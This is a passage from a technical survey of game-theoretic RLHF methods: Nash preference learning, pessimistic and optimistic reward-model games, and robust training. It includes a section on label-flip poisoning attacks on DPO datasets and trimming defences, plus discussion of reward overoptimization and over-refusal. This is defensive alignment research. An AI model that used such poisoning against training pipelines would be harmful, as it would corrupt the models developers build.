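The algorithm needs about T⁴/4 comparisons over T rounds. By round t it has stored about t² responses, and it compares each with t samples, so round 100 alone takes about a million comparisons. Halving the average error takes four times as many rounds and so 256 times as many comparisons. Nan and colleagues didn't try to optimise the batches, and they say better sampling could reduce them. Their language-model version, DENPO, replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation that takes less computation but isn't covered by the theorem.

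A variant called BENPO fits a preference model, solves a game in every round and searches for uncertain responses to each prompt. Its total duality gap over T rounds grows only with log T, again with no exponential dependence on 1/β.

### Is greedy sampling already efficient?

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, seem to contradict all this. Their learner has no explorer. In each round it compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, refits P̂ to all the results, and moves to the exact equilibrium of the regularised game for P̂. With N candidate preference functions, its regret is at most of order

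exp(1/β) × d × log(NT/δ).

The total loss grows as log T because the KL penalty makes the objective curved. Near the maximum of a curved objective, an error of size e in the estimated win rates causes a loss of only about e²/β. After t comparisons e is roughly 1/√t, so the loss in round t is proportional to 1/t, and these losses add up to about log T. Without the penalty, the loss in each round would be proportional to e and the total to √T.

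The penalty also limits how much exploration is necessary. As with INPO's exact updates, no solution can make a response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Samples from the reference will therefore eventually include every response that matters, but this can take a very long time when β is small. The factor exp(1/β) is about 2.7 for β = 1 and about 10^43 for β = 0.01.

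The results are compatible because Wu and colleagues call a method efficient if its regret grows slowly with T while β stays fixed, whereas Nan and colleagues also require that it not grow exponentially in 1/β. The learners also differ. Greedy sampling needs a list of preference functions that includes the true one and must solve every fitted game exactly, while INPO fits no preference model and takes one mirror descent step per round.

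Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. The three-response game suggests that greedy sampling can't avoid it entirely. The hypothesis that all responses tie fits comparisons of b with b perfectly, and its equilibrium is the reference policy. A greedy learner that settles on this hypothesis therefore waits as long as INPO. In Wu and colleagues' simulations with six responses, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than methods that explore deliberately, but they set β = 1, where the exponential factor hardly matters.

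The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the dependence on the size of the model class.

| Method | Fits a preference model and solves games | Needed for an error of ε | Exponential in 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main policy with enhancer | Yes | 1/ε² comparisons | No |
| Greedy sampling | Yes | 1/ε comparisons | Yes |
| ENPO | No | 1/ε⁸ comparisons | No |
| BENPO | Yes | 1/ε rounds | No |

### Modelling preferences that can cycle

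Three of these methods need a class of preference functions that is small enough to learn but still allows cycles. Ye and colleagues give a language model both responses, labelled A and B, and use its probability of answering "A" as the estimated probability that A is preferred. Such a model may be biased towards the first response, so they randomise the order in training. Even so, the probabilities of "A" in the two orders may still not add up to one.

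A bilinear model guarantees it by construction. It turns each response into a list of d numbers, its embedding φ(y), and sets

P(y ≻ y') = σ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y')),

where Θ is a skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that Θᵀ = −Θ. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score, so the probabilities add up to one. The model is also cheaper to use, since comparing eight responses takes eight embeddings instead of 28 readings of a pair.

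With d = 2, the score of (u, v) against (u', v') can be uv' − vu'. If every response has the embedding (r(y), 1), this score equals r(y) − r(y'), which is the Bradley-Terry model. Other embeddings can produce cycles. Placing A at (1, 0), B at (0, 2.20) and C at (−0.385, −0.405) reproduces our earlier cycle, in which A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. More complicated patterns need a matrix of higher rank, 2r, which gives a score that is the sum of r scores of this kind.

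Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove regret bounds for this class when the embeddings are known in advance. For greedy sampling, the bound is of order

d⁴ (log T)²/(β C_min) or d² √(T/C_min), whichever is smaller,

up to logarithmic factors. C_min is a constant from their assumption that the available responses cover the feature space well. The bound holds for any strongly convex penalty, a broad family that includes KL, so the slow growth with T isn't peculiar to KL.

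With embeddings of 1,000 numbers, d⁴ is a trillion, and neither expression is informative until the learner has made trillions of comparisons. Lee and colleagues also analyse a simpler method, explore-then-commit, which explores for an initial period, fits a low-rank Θ, and then plays the equilibrium of the fitted game. Its regret is of order √(rT/β)/C_min², or r^(1/3) T^(2/3)/C_min^(4/3) if that is smaller. This bound doesn't depend explicitly on d, so it is better when d is large and the coverage is good.

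Nan and colleagues list the greedy bound among those that are exponential in 1/β. The formula has no such factor, so the disagreement is probably about what the coverage assumption requires.

### Can every policy along the way be good?

A learner with low regret can still use a bad policy now and then. This matters if users see the responses the learner compares, for example when a chatbot shows two answers and asks which is better. A guarantee for the learner's current policy at every time t rules out these occasional bad policies.

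If each player sees only its own choice and the result, such a guarantee takes many more rounds for the last policies than for the average policies. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Fiegel and colleagues that the best possible rate for the last policies' duality gap after t rounds is t^(−1/3) in expectation and t^(−1/4) with high probability. Average policies achieve t^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at the rate t^(−1/2), a million at t^(−1/3) and 100 million at t^(−1/4).

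Hait and colleagues prove that the last policies can also achieve t^(−1/2), with high probability, if the players see each other's choices. Suppose a player gives A and loses. If it knows that the opponent gave C, the result helps it estimate P(A ≻ C), which stays the same as the policies change. Otherwise, it learns only about A's win rate against the opponent's current policy, which soon changes.

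Preference learning is the favourable case because one system chooses both responses and records them before the judge sees them. Sparring, in which two bandit learners compete, loses this advantage because each learner observes only whether it won.

Exploration is difficult even when both responses are recorded. In a version of the three-response game where b beats c only slightly more than half the time, the learner has to compare c with b to find out whether "always c" is a safe policy, even though b loses to a every time. It can't drop bad responses, as it could if each response had a fixed reward.

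Random exploration is too slow. If each player picks at random in a share γ of rounds, its gap rises by about γ. Two rarely chosen responses meet in only about γ² of the rounds, so the estimation error is about 1/(γ√t). The best γ is t^(−1/4), which gives a gap of the same order. Hait and colleagues instead solve the estimated game with a log-barrier penalty, which grows without limit as any response's probability approaches zero. Poor responses therefore keep a small probability that depends on how poor they are estimated to be. The policy changes only about log t times in t rounds.

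The guarantee applies when the list of responses is short enough to estimate the preference between every pair, and it weakens as the list grows. A developer who pays annotators and releases only the final model has an easier task, because the compared responses don't have to be good. The developer can compare all pairs equally often and then solve the estimated game, which also gives an error of order t^(−1/2).

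## What changes when the opponent is a reward model?

Every game so far has compared one policy with another. In a second family of methods, the opponent chooses the reward model instead. Many reward models can fit the same recorded comparisons about equally well. The policy tries to earn a high reward, while the opponent looks for a reward model that still fits the comparisons but gives the policy a low reward. These methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, so they can't represent preference cycles, but they protect the policy against errors in the reward model.

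### The worst reward model that fits

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* writes the game as

max over π of min over r of α[E_π r(y) − E_base r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r).

L(r) is the usual reward-model loss on the recorded pairs. E_π averages over responses from the policy, and E_base averages over responses from a fixed baseline policy. The weight α sets how much lowering the policy's reward counts in the opponent's objective, relative to fitting the data. Without the baseline, the opponent could lower the policy's reward without changing L(r) by subtracting a constant from every score.

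Suppose A has beaten B in 73 of 100 comparisons, no comparison includes C, and the baseline always gives B. An ordinary reward model scores A about 0.99 above B. It also scores C, despite having no data on it, and if that score happens to be 2 above B's, a policy that maximises reward will always give C.

The opponent removes this incentive. If scores must stay within 3 points of B's, the opponent can put C 3 points below B without increasing L(r). Lowering A's score increases L(r), so with α = 0.005 the opponent reduces A's lead only from 0.99 to 0.97. The policy therefore favors A.

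### From the game to a supervised loss

Solving this game directly would mean training two networks against each other. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* reduces it to a single loss, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), in four steps:

1. **Swap the order**, so that the minimum over r comes first and the maximum over π second.
2. **Solve for the policy.** With r fixed, the policy faces the ordinary RLHF problem. Its solution is π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, and its value is β log Z. What remains is to minimise α[β log Z − E_base r(y)] + L(r) over r.
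3. **Write the reward in terms of the policy**, as in DPO: r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The two log Z terms in the bracket cancel, which leaves −β E_base log π_r(y) plus a constant.
4. **Do the same in L(r).** The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so log Z cancels again and L(r) becomes the DPO loss.

The result is

minimise over π: DPO loss + αβ × E_base[−log π(y)].

The second term is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, applied to the baseline's responses. In our example, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so it doesn't limit C's probability. The SFT term is lower when the policy gives the baseline's responses more often. Moving C's probability to A and B, in proportion to their current probabilities, lowers this term without changing the ratio.

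Like IPO, DPO can make both responses in a pair less likely, as long as the losing one falls further. Changing β doesn't prevent this, because for a given pair β affects only the size of the gradient. If the baseline consists of the winning responses, as it did in the paper's experiments, the SFT term directly pushes their probabilities up.

### When is the swap valid?

The set of reward models has to be compact (for example, closed and bounded), and the objective has to be "convex-like" in the reward model. Convex-like means that for any two reward models and any weighted average of their objective values, some model in the set does at least as well as that average for the opponent, against every policy. A convex set meets this condition because it contains the average of any two of its reward models. Reward models that are linear in fixed features, with bounded weights, form a convex set.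 Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, since a network may be unable to reproduce the average of two others' outputs.

The swap also has to give the right policy. In the game with expert and novice readers, every reply to the opponent's equilibrium strategy earned 0.6, so a best reply could still be easy to exploit. The KL penalty prevents this by leaving only one best reply to each reward model. The policy from step 2 therefore also solves the original max-min problem.

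The paper proves that RPO's expected reward falls short of any rival policy's by an amount that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, if the data cover the rival's responses, though not necessarily those of every possible policy. But the main term in this bound contains the factor (1 + exp(R))², where R is the range of the rewards. This factor is about 14 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5, so keeping the term the same size when R rises from 1 to 5 would take about 2.6 million times as many comparisons.

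In tests on two models with about 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56% and 54% of the time. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. RPO also kept the winning responses more likely during training, but that is weak evidence of better alignment because its loss rewards this.

### What replaces self-play?

Self-play worked in the preference game because both players had the same options. It isn't possible when one player picks responses and the other picks scores.

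Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, combine a no-regret policy with an opponent that always gives its best reply. In each round of their method, SPAC, the two players make these updates:

r_t minimises E[r(y) − r(y')] + λL(r)

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η r_t(y))

Here y is a fresh response from π_t and y' comes from the reference policy. The policy's update is Hedge with r_t as the gain.

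To see why symmetry isn't needed, let F(π, r) be the quantity that the reward model minimises. A policy's worst case is its lowest F over all reward models. Suppose the policy's regret over T rounds is at most G, and let π̄ be the average of its T policies. Then, for any rival π,

worst case of π̄ ≥ average of F(π_t, r_t) ≥ average of F(π, r_t) − G/T ≥ worst case of π − G/T.

The first step holds because F is linear in the policy, so the value of π̄ under any model is the average of the π_t's values under that model, and each π_t has its lowest value under r_t. The second step is the definition of regret. The third holds because the rival's value under each r_t is at least its worst-case value. So the average policy's worst-case value approaches the best that any policy can achieve.

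Ji and colleagues also account for the error from having only n comparisons. They prove that the policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks as 1/√n + 1/√T, if the data cover the best policy's responses. Their guarantee has the familiar weakness of applying to the mixture of all the policies.

The language-model version uses the DPO substitution to merge the two updates. Since r_t(y) equals (1/η) log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) plus a constant, the next policy minimises

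(1/η) × average of [log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y')/π_t(y'))] + λ × DPO loss with π_t as the reference.

The first term makes the model's fresh responses less likely relative to the recorded ones. In the theory, λ grows as √n, but this made training numerically unstable, so Ji and colleagues smoothed the first term and set λ = 1. Three rounds of training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks from 60.1 to 64.5, compared with 62.0 for DPO. They tested single policies instead of the mixture and used one random seed.

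### Pessimism without a KL penalty

RPO's derivation requires the KL penalty, but the opponent already discourages the policy from giving unfamiliar responses. Xu, Kang and colleagues argue in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) that using both is too cautious. Their method, PET, drops the penalty and restricts the policy to best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score.

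This makes the policy's side of the game easy. Among all ways of choosing one of n responses, picking the highest-scoring one earns the most under that score. The remaining problem is

minimise over r: E[r(best of n)] − E[r(reference response)] + w × L(r).

Each training step draws n responses, finds the one the reward model currently scores highest, and follows the gradient that lowers that score relative to the reference response's while keeping L(r) small. The developer then trains a policy on the finished reward model in the usual way.

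Xu and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts, using models with 1 billion parameters. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the policy's summary to a human's:

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, maximising the ordinary reward produced very poor summaries, but maximising the pessimistic reward did not, even though the policy moved far from the reference (a KL divergence of 114). Pessimism therefore worked as a substitute for the penalty, but the best result was only 0.6 percentage points higher.

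PET's theorem gives a 1/√N guarantee against any best-of-n policy that the data cover. It doesn't require a convex set of reward models, as RPO's equivalence result does, but it probably should. Suppose the reference always gives response c and the data cover only b and c. The true rewards are −5 for a, 0.5 for b, 0 for c and 2 for d. A second reward model gives b and c the same scores but gives a 1 and d 0. Both models fit the data equally well, and the minimisation picks the second because its highest score is lower. Best-of-n sampling with a large n then nearly always gives a, the worst response. If the set also contained averages of the two models, one with a weight of 1/8 on the true rewards would give both a and d a score of 0.25, so b would have the highest score.

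### Optimism when more data are coming

A pessimistic learner never tries C, so it can't find out if C is excellent. Pessimism is reasonable with a fixed dataset, because no later comparison could correct a mistake. When the learner can request new comparisons, optimism makes sense instead. The learner can assume that C is as good as the data allow, give C, and let the judge compare it. If C is bad, it loses the comparison, and reward models that overrate it no longer fit the data.

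Two algorithms from 2024, VPO and XPO, work this way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, give their shared objective. If we subtract a baseline as before, it becomes

max over r and π of α[E_π r(y) − E_base r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)] − L(r).

Both choices now maximise, so there is no opponent and no saddle point, and the order of the two maximisations doesn't matter. The same substitutions as for RPO give the same loss with one sign reversed:

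minimise over π: DPO loss − αβ × E_base[−log π(y)].

The extra term now makes the baseline's responses less likely. In our example, this moves probability from A and B to C.

### Why large reward gaps are expensive

Chen and colleagues point out that the earlier guarantees for optimistic methods need a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the reward range, because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens at large reward gaps. Suppose the best response scores 5 points more than the current policy's response. Against an opponent level with the current response, the best response wins 99.3% of the time and the current one wins 50%, so the difference is easy to detect. Against an opponent 5 points weaker, they win 99.995% and 99.3% of the time, and detecting the difference takes far more comparisons. A learner faces this problem when it keeps comparing an improved policy with the original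 reference policy.

The SE-POPO algorithm replaces the optimistic reward with an optimistic win rate against the sampler, the policy that supplies the second response. It also trains in intervals and uses the policy from each interval as the sampler for the next, so the comparisons stay close.

A lemma shows that if the current response is no more than 1 point better than the sampler's, its reward shortfall from the best response is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate, where R is the reward range. This factor grows linearly with R instead of exponentially. Replacing the sampler matters because the lemma doesn't apply once the policy is far ahead of it. With both changes, the number of comparisons grows only polynomially with R.

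### Keeping the opponent online

It is also possible to gather new data and keep the pessimistic opponent, if another part of the algorithm does the exploring. Jia (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, calls this approach PbPO. Each round of the theoretical version goes as follows:

1. Make the previous policy the new reference, π_ref.
2. Choose an "enhancer" policy whose responses differ from the reference's in the ways that past comparisons say least about (the exploration idea from the last section), and compare one response from each.
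3. Keep every reward model whose log-likelihood on all the comparisons is within ζ of the best one's. This is the confidence set.
4. Choose the policy that maximises the minimum, over the confidence set, of E_π r(y) − E_ref r(y).

Leaving the policy unchanged scores zero in step 4, so the solution scores at least zero. An exact update therefore never makes the policy worse, as long as the true reward is in the confidence set. The enhancer ensures progress by picking the policy with the greatest uncertainty relative to the reference. The uncertainty about the best policy can't exceed this maximum, and repeated comparisons reduce it.

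If rewards are linear in d known features, regret after K rounds is of order κd√K, up to logarithmic factors. Jia also proves that no algorithm can improve on d√K. The two bounds differ by a factor of κ, the inverse of the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve, and κ grows exponentially with the largest reward difference. It is about 150 for a difference of 5 and 22,000 for a difference of 10, so "nearly optimal" is accurate only when rewards are close together. When each token in a response of H tokens has its own reward, the regret bound becomes κdH^(3/2)√K.

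A confidence set of neural networks is impractical, so the version for language models replaces it with a weighted loss. The policy takes gradient steps to raise its reward, and the reward model takes steps to lower

E_π r(y) − E_ref r(y) − λ × (log-likelihood of the comparisons).

Jia trained two 7-billion-parameter models for 300 rounds of 32 comparisons each, with GPT-4 as the judge. The models averaged 57.6 and 72.4 on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 50.8 and 67.6 for the best competing methods. Replacing the game with an ordinary reward model reduced performance more than removing the enhancer did. With λ = 0, the reward model failed to learn, as we would expect when nothing ties the opponent to the data.

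### A policy that exposes the reward model's errors

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu et al., May 2026) proposes a game whose main product is the reward model. The reward model minimises its training loss, while the policy is trained, subject to a KL penalty, to produce responses on which that loss is high. The policy thus supplies difficult training examples and produces new ones as it changes.

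Their method, SAVE, uses no new labels from people or other judges. It adds a second output to the reward model, an anchor V(x) that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to prompt x. Each step has three parts:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. SAVE computes how far each score lies from the anchor and discards the closest ones. At first it discards those within about 1.1 points, and it stops discarding any halfway through training.
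2. The reward model's update raises the scores of responses above the anchor and lowers those below it. The anchor moves towards the group's average score.
3. The policy takes an ordinary reinforcement learning step on the updated scores.

The third part maximises reward, not the reward model's loss. Wang and colleagues prove that the two directions agree locally, but under strong assumptions. They assume that pursuing reward leads to responses where the reward model makes larger errors, that its loss rises with these errors, and that the KL penalty doesn't cancel the effect. The second assumption is doubtful because the reward model supplies its own labels. If it confidently overrates a bad response, that response lies above the anchor, and the update raises the response's score further. The proof also doesn't establish convergence to a saddle point.

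The anchor does avoid one kind of false label. When asked about the topic of a passage, the policy gave two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography". Their scores, 7.47 and 7.72, were both above the anchor of 5.38, so SAVE treated both as good. A simpler method that pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest would have trained the reward model to separate their scores.

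SAVE raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. Further training on a fixed preference dataset reached 76.4%, and SAVE with a frozen policy reached 76.5%. Updating the policy thus added 0.8 percentage points, about two thirds of which came from one benchmark, JudgeBench. With a different policy model, updating the policy added only 0.3 points.

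## What changes when an adversary picks the annotators, labels or prompts?

The methods in the last section take the recorded comparisons as given, and their opponent picks a reward model that fits them. But the comparisons may themselves be misleading. Annotators may favour long answers, someone may have tampered with the labels, or users may send prompts unlike those in training. A developer can prepare for this by letting an opponent choose where the data come from:

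minimise over π the maximum over q in U of loss(π; q).

Here q is a data source, and U is the set of sources the developer wants to guard against. If the real source is in U, the policy's real loss can't exceed its worst-case loss. A larger U covers more sources, but guarding against ones that may never occur usually makes the policy worse on the most likely one. If U contains a single source, this is ordinary training.

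| What the adversary picks | Allowed choices | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Preference functions within ρ of the assumed one for every pair | ρ |
| Weights on goals | Distributions over weights that are not too concentrated | A cap on concentration |
| Labels | Datasets with at most K flipped labels | K |
| Prompts | Permitted variations on ordinary prompts | How far a variation may go |
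| Penalties for breaking constraints | Any penalty from zero upwards | Nothing, unless the developer adds a cap |

### A judge who may be wrong

*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* builds on SAIL, a 2024 method that treats online training as two nested problems. The outer problem is to fit a reward model to comparisons, as in ordinary RLHF. The inner problem is to find the best policy for that reward model under a KL penalty. That policy generates the responses being compared, so changing the reward model also changes the data used to fit it.

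Writing the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does, merges the two problems into one loss:

L(π) = average of −log σ(β h(y_w, y_l)).

Both responses come from π, and h(y, y') again measures how much more the policy favours y over y' than the reference policy does.

Training can lower this loss by producing pairs that are easy to judge. Online IPO avoids this problem by treating sampled responses as fixed. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform. RLHF with the correct reward gives A 90% of the time, but L(π) is lowest when the policy gives A only about 75% of the time. This is because two identical responses always have a loss of ln 2 (about 0.693), and the policy produces fewer such pairs if it gives B more often.

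In the robust version, the adversary may change the judge's preference by up to ρ for every prompt and pair. The inner maximum turns out to be simple. If y wins instead of y', the loss on that pair changes by −βh(y, y'), so the expected loss is linear in the probability that y wins. The adversary does the most damage by moving that probability the full distance ρ against the response that the policy favours. This adds ρβ|h| to the loss, and so

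worst-case loss = L(π) + ρβ × average of |h(y, y')|.

The developer doesn't have to search over judges. The formula only requires the assumed probabilities to stay more than ρ away from 0 and 1.

For a single fixed pair, the extra term moves the preference towards 50% by ρ and treats anything within ρ of 50% as a tie. With ρ = 0.1, the policy learns from a 70% preference as if it were 60%, and ignores a 58% preference. A larger ρ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference.

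The training algorithm samples pairs from the current policy, has the assumed judge label them, and takes a gradient step on both terms. The paper proves that the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the squared gradient of a smoothed version of the loss below ε. The proof assumes finitely many responses and log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features. Because the average of |h| is no longer convex when the pairs also come from the policy, the proof guarantees only an approximately stationary point, which may not be the best policy. The guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from the run, not to the last one.

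The experiment used 12 candidate responses per prompt and a policy with seven parameters. The training judge's preferences differed from the ideal judge's by up to 0.075, in favour of responses with a misleading style. The results are averages over ten runs:

| Training | Loss under the ideal judge | Average of \|h\| | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 0.6923 | 0.4928 | 0.6960 |
| Robust SAIL | 0.6931 | 0.0025 | 0.6932 |

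A policy identical to the reference would have a loss of 0.6931 under every judge. The robust policy has learned so little that it barely differs from the reference, which is the main reason it is safe. Ordinary SAIL also learned little, improving on the reference by only 0.0008 under the ideal judge. The experiment confirms that the penalty reduces sensitivity to the judge, but it doesn't show that a policy can be both robust and useful.

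### Weights on groups and goals

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies the worst-case idea to groups of annotators with different tastes. It estimates a reward for each group and maximises the expected reward of the worst-off group. In our earlier example, the majority values response X at 0.9 and Y at 0.5, while the minority values them at 0 and 1. The max-min policy gives X about 36% of the time, so each group gets an average value of 0.64. Always giving Y raises the overall average to 0.70 but lowers the majority's value to 0.5.

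The policy has to compromise here because it has no information about the user's group. MAESTRO, the method in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026), puts the desired trade-off in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". An ideal policy would then give the best response for every set of weights without compromising. The adversary instead chooses which weights the policy is trained on.

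It does this through a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over weights that add up to one. With two goals it has two parameters, α₁ and α₂. Setting both to 1 makes all trade-offs equally likely, larger equal values favour balanced weights, and smaller ones favour the extremes. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw weights from the current distribution, generate responses, and estimate g_i, the rate at which the average weighted reward would rise if α_i increased.
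2. Update each parameter by α_i ← α_i exp(−ηg_i), and keep it within fixed limits.
3. Draw new weights from the updated distribution and train the policy on the weighted reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Step 2 is mirror descent, which resembles Hedge except that the parameters don't have to add up to 1, because their total controls how concentrated the distribution is. If both parameters start at 1, with η = 0.1, g₁ = −0.15 and g₂ = 0.12, they become 1.015 and 0.988, and the average weight on the first goal rises from 0.500 to 0.507. In step 1, the adversary uses each response's rank within the batch instead of its raw reward, so that a goal with larger rewards doesn't dominate.

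Without the limits, the adversary would put all its probability on the worst set of weights, because the expected reward is linear in the distribution. Suppose the policy earns 0.50 when the prompt favours helpfulness and 0.51 when it favours harmlessness. Training would cover only the first case until its reward passed 0.51, then switch entirely to the second. The limits keep the distribution spread over nearby weights, so the training mix changes gradually. But the policy gets less protection at the worst point, although this difference disappears as the developer raises the upper limit.

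A policy can earn a low reward even when more practice wouldn't help. When two goals conflict, even the best policy may earn less with balanced weights than with all the weight on either goal. The adversary may then keep choosing balanced weights after the policy has nothing left to learn from them.

The researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B to balance harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and to write summaries that are both short and faithful. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of assistant conversations, they compared the adversary with three fixed Dirichlet distributions. The distribution with both parameters set to 5 was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. The adversary matched or beat all three on both pairs, which is the most direct evidence that it helps.

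MAESTRO also used 8.95 GPU-hours on one task, compared with about 19 to 20 for methods that combine a few models or condition a single one. Training eleven separate models took 102 GPU-hours, or about 9.3 each, so MAESTRO used less than they did because it trains one model instead of eleven.

### Flipped labels

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider a fixed dataset of N comparisons in which an adversary has swapped the winner and loser in at most K of them. The developer knows K but not which labels are wrong.

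Their defence relies on the fact that, in DPO with log-linear policies, flipping a label changes the gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the policy's current parameters. Let v be the difference between the features of the winner and the loser, and let z be the number inside the σ of the DPO loss. The gradient for the pair is β(σ(z) − 1)v with the correct label and βσ(z)v with the flipped one, so the difference is βv. The developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage each flip could do. This damage score, s = β‖v‖, is the same whether or not someone has flipped the label.

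Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores, without trying to guess which labels are wrong. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight. If δ is the highest score left after trimming, Trim-K's gradient differs from that of DPO on clean data by at most

(Kδ + sum of the K highest scores)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The first term covers the loss of good data, and the second covers flips among the remaining pairs. Suppose K = 100, N = 1,000, and 100 pairs have a score of 1 while the rest have a score of 0.2. Trimming the 100 high-scoring pairs reduces the largest gradient shift that flips can cause from 0.1 to 0.022. But trimming them could itself shift the gradient by up to 0.12, even if every label were correct.

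The total bound is never smaller than the corresponding bound for ordinary DPO, which is the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. The total bound therefore doesn't prove that trimming is better than doing nothing. Trimming helps when the policy would have learned much the same from the discarded pairs as from the remaining ones, because discarding them then does much less harm than its bound allows.

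The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. The researchers measured each policy's KL divergence from a policy trained on clean labels, so lower is better. When the flips fell on the highest-scoring pairs, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This is the ideal case for Trim-K, because it removes exactly the flipped pairs.

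Against flips chosen to steer the policy towards a particular target, Yang and colleagues added a penalty for moving the parameters away from the reference. The divergence was then 0.130 without trimming and 0.118 with it, so trimming still helped, but much less. They also found that with fewer flips, the lost data and the penalty could do more harm than the flips. If K is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the developer throws away good comparisons.

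### Prompts and softer worst cases

Adversarial preference learning, a method from 2025, lets the opponent choose the prompts. In general terms, its objective is

minimise over π the maximum over a of E[loss(π; x')], with x' drawn from a(x),

where a is a second model that turns an ordinary prompt x into a harder one, x'. A policy that gave the best possible response to every prompt would be optimal whatever the opponent chose. The choice matters because one network has to handle all prompts and can practise on only some of them. If the harder prompts are too unlike real ones, the policy may get worse at ordinary requests, for example by refusing too often.

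A developer can also prepare for a range of bad cases instead of the single worst one. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces averages in the preference game with risk measures, which give more weight to bad outcomes. One example is the average over the worst 10% of cases. This equals the worst average an adversary can produce by reweighting the data, if no case can get more than ten times its usual weight, so the problem is still a min-max game. Raising 10% to 100% gives the ordinary average.

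The developer can apply a risk measure to the prompts, the sampled responses, the groups of annotators or the opponent's responses. Applying it to prompts or sampled responses changes what training concentrates on but not the ideal policy for each prompt. The solution does change when the risk measure is applied to annotator groups or the opponent's responses. With annotator groups, for example, a response that wins 60% of comparisons in every group ranks above one that wins 90% in two thirds of the groups and none in the rest, although both average 60%.

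Self-play still works if both players apply the same risk measure to their own win rates, because they then face the same problem. But convergence is harder because risk measures aren't linear, so the preferences no longer fully cancel out in the convergence calculation. What remains can counteract the KL penalty. Horwitz and colleagues prove that an extragradient method converges at a linear rate if β is large enough to outweigh this effect. β may have to be larger when the players are more risk-averse.

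Small samples also cause a problem because, for many risk measures, an estimate from m responses has a bias of order 1/m, which more training steps don't remove. Horwitz and colleagues therefore estimate the bias during training and subtract it from the gradient. In a small simulated game with m = 15, this reduced the remaining squared error from about 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

### Searching for a preference model's mistakes

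An adversary can also help improve the judge. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) train two policies to find comparisons that a preference model gets wrong, so that people can label them. The policies can't check the true preference during training, so they use disagreement instead, measured by the variance Var(y, y') of the predictions of five preference models trained on separate data.

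The game has the same leader π and follower ω as Stackelberg learning, but the payoff is now disagreement:

min over π of max over ω of E[Var(y, y')] + τ_L KL(π ‖ π_ref) − τ_F KL(ω ‖ ω_ref).

The follower looks for an alternative that the five models disagree about, and the leader looks for responses that leave few such alternatives. A follower trained against a fixed leader could just learn that leader's quirks.

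Both players use mirror descent, with step sizes η_L and η_F chosen so that η_L τ_L < η_F τ_F ≤ 1. Formenti and colleagues prove that the last policies converge to the unique solution. As in Stackelberg learning, the follower has a fixed target for each response, and each update removes a fraction η_F τ_F of the remaining error in its log-probabilities. As the follower settles, so does the leader's target, and the bound on the leader's divergence is multiplied by 1 − η_L τ_L each round. If η_L τ_L = 0.05, the bound falls by a factor of 100 in 90 rounds.

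The theorem also holds with any other payoff in place of the variance, including the preference function. It therefore implies last-iterate convergence for a mirror descent version of the game that Pásztor and colleagues studied, at least for tabular policies.

The experiments used small models, with another language model as the judge in place of humans. Disagreement among the five models was a moderately good sign of error. Their average prediction matched the judge on 92.0% of comparisons in the tenth with the least disagreement, and on 59.4% in the tenth with the most. The next table compares the trained leader and follower with the models they started from. "High disagreement" means more disagreement than in 90% of the starting models' comparisons.

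| Share of comparisons | Untrained pair | Trained pair |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| High disagreement and wrong | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Wrong overall | 34.3% | 19.4% |
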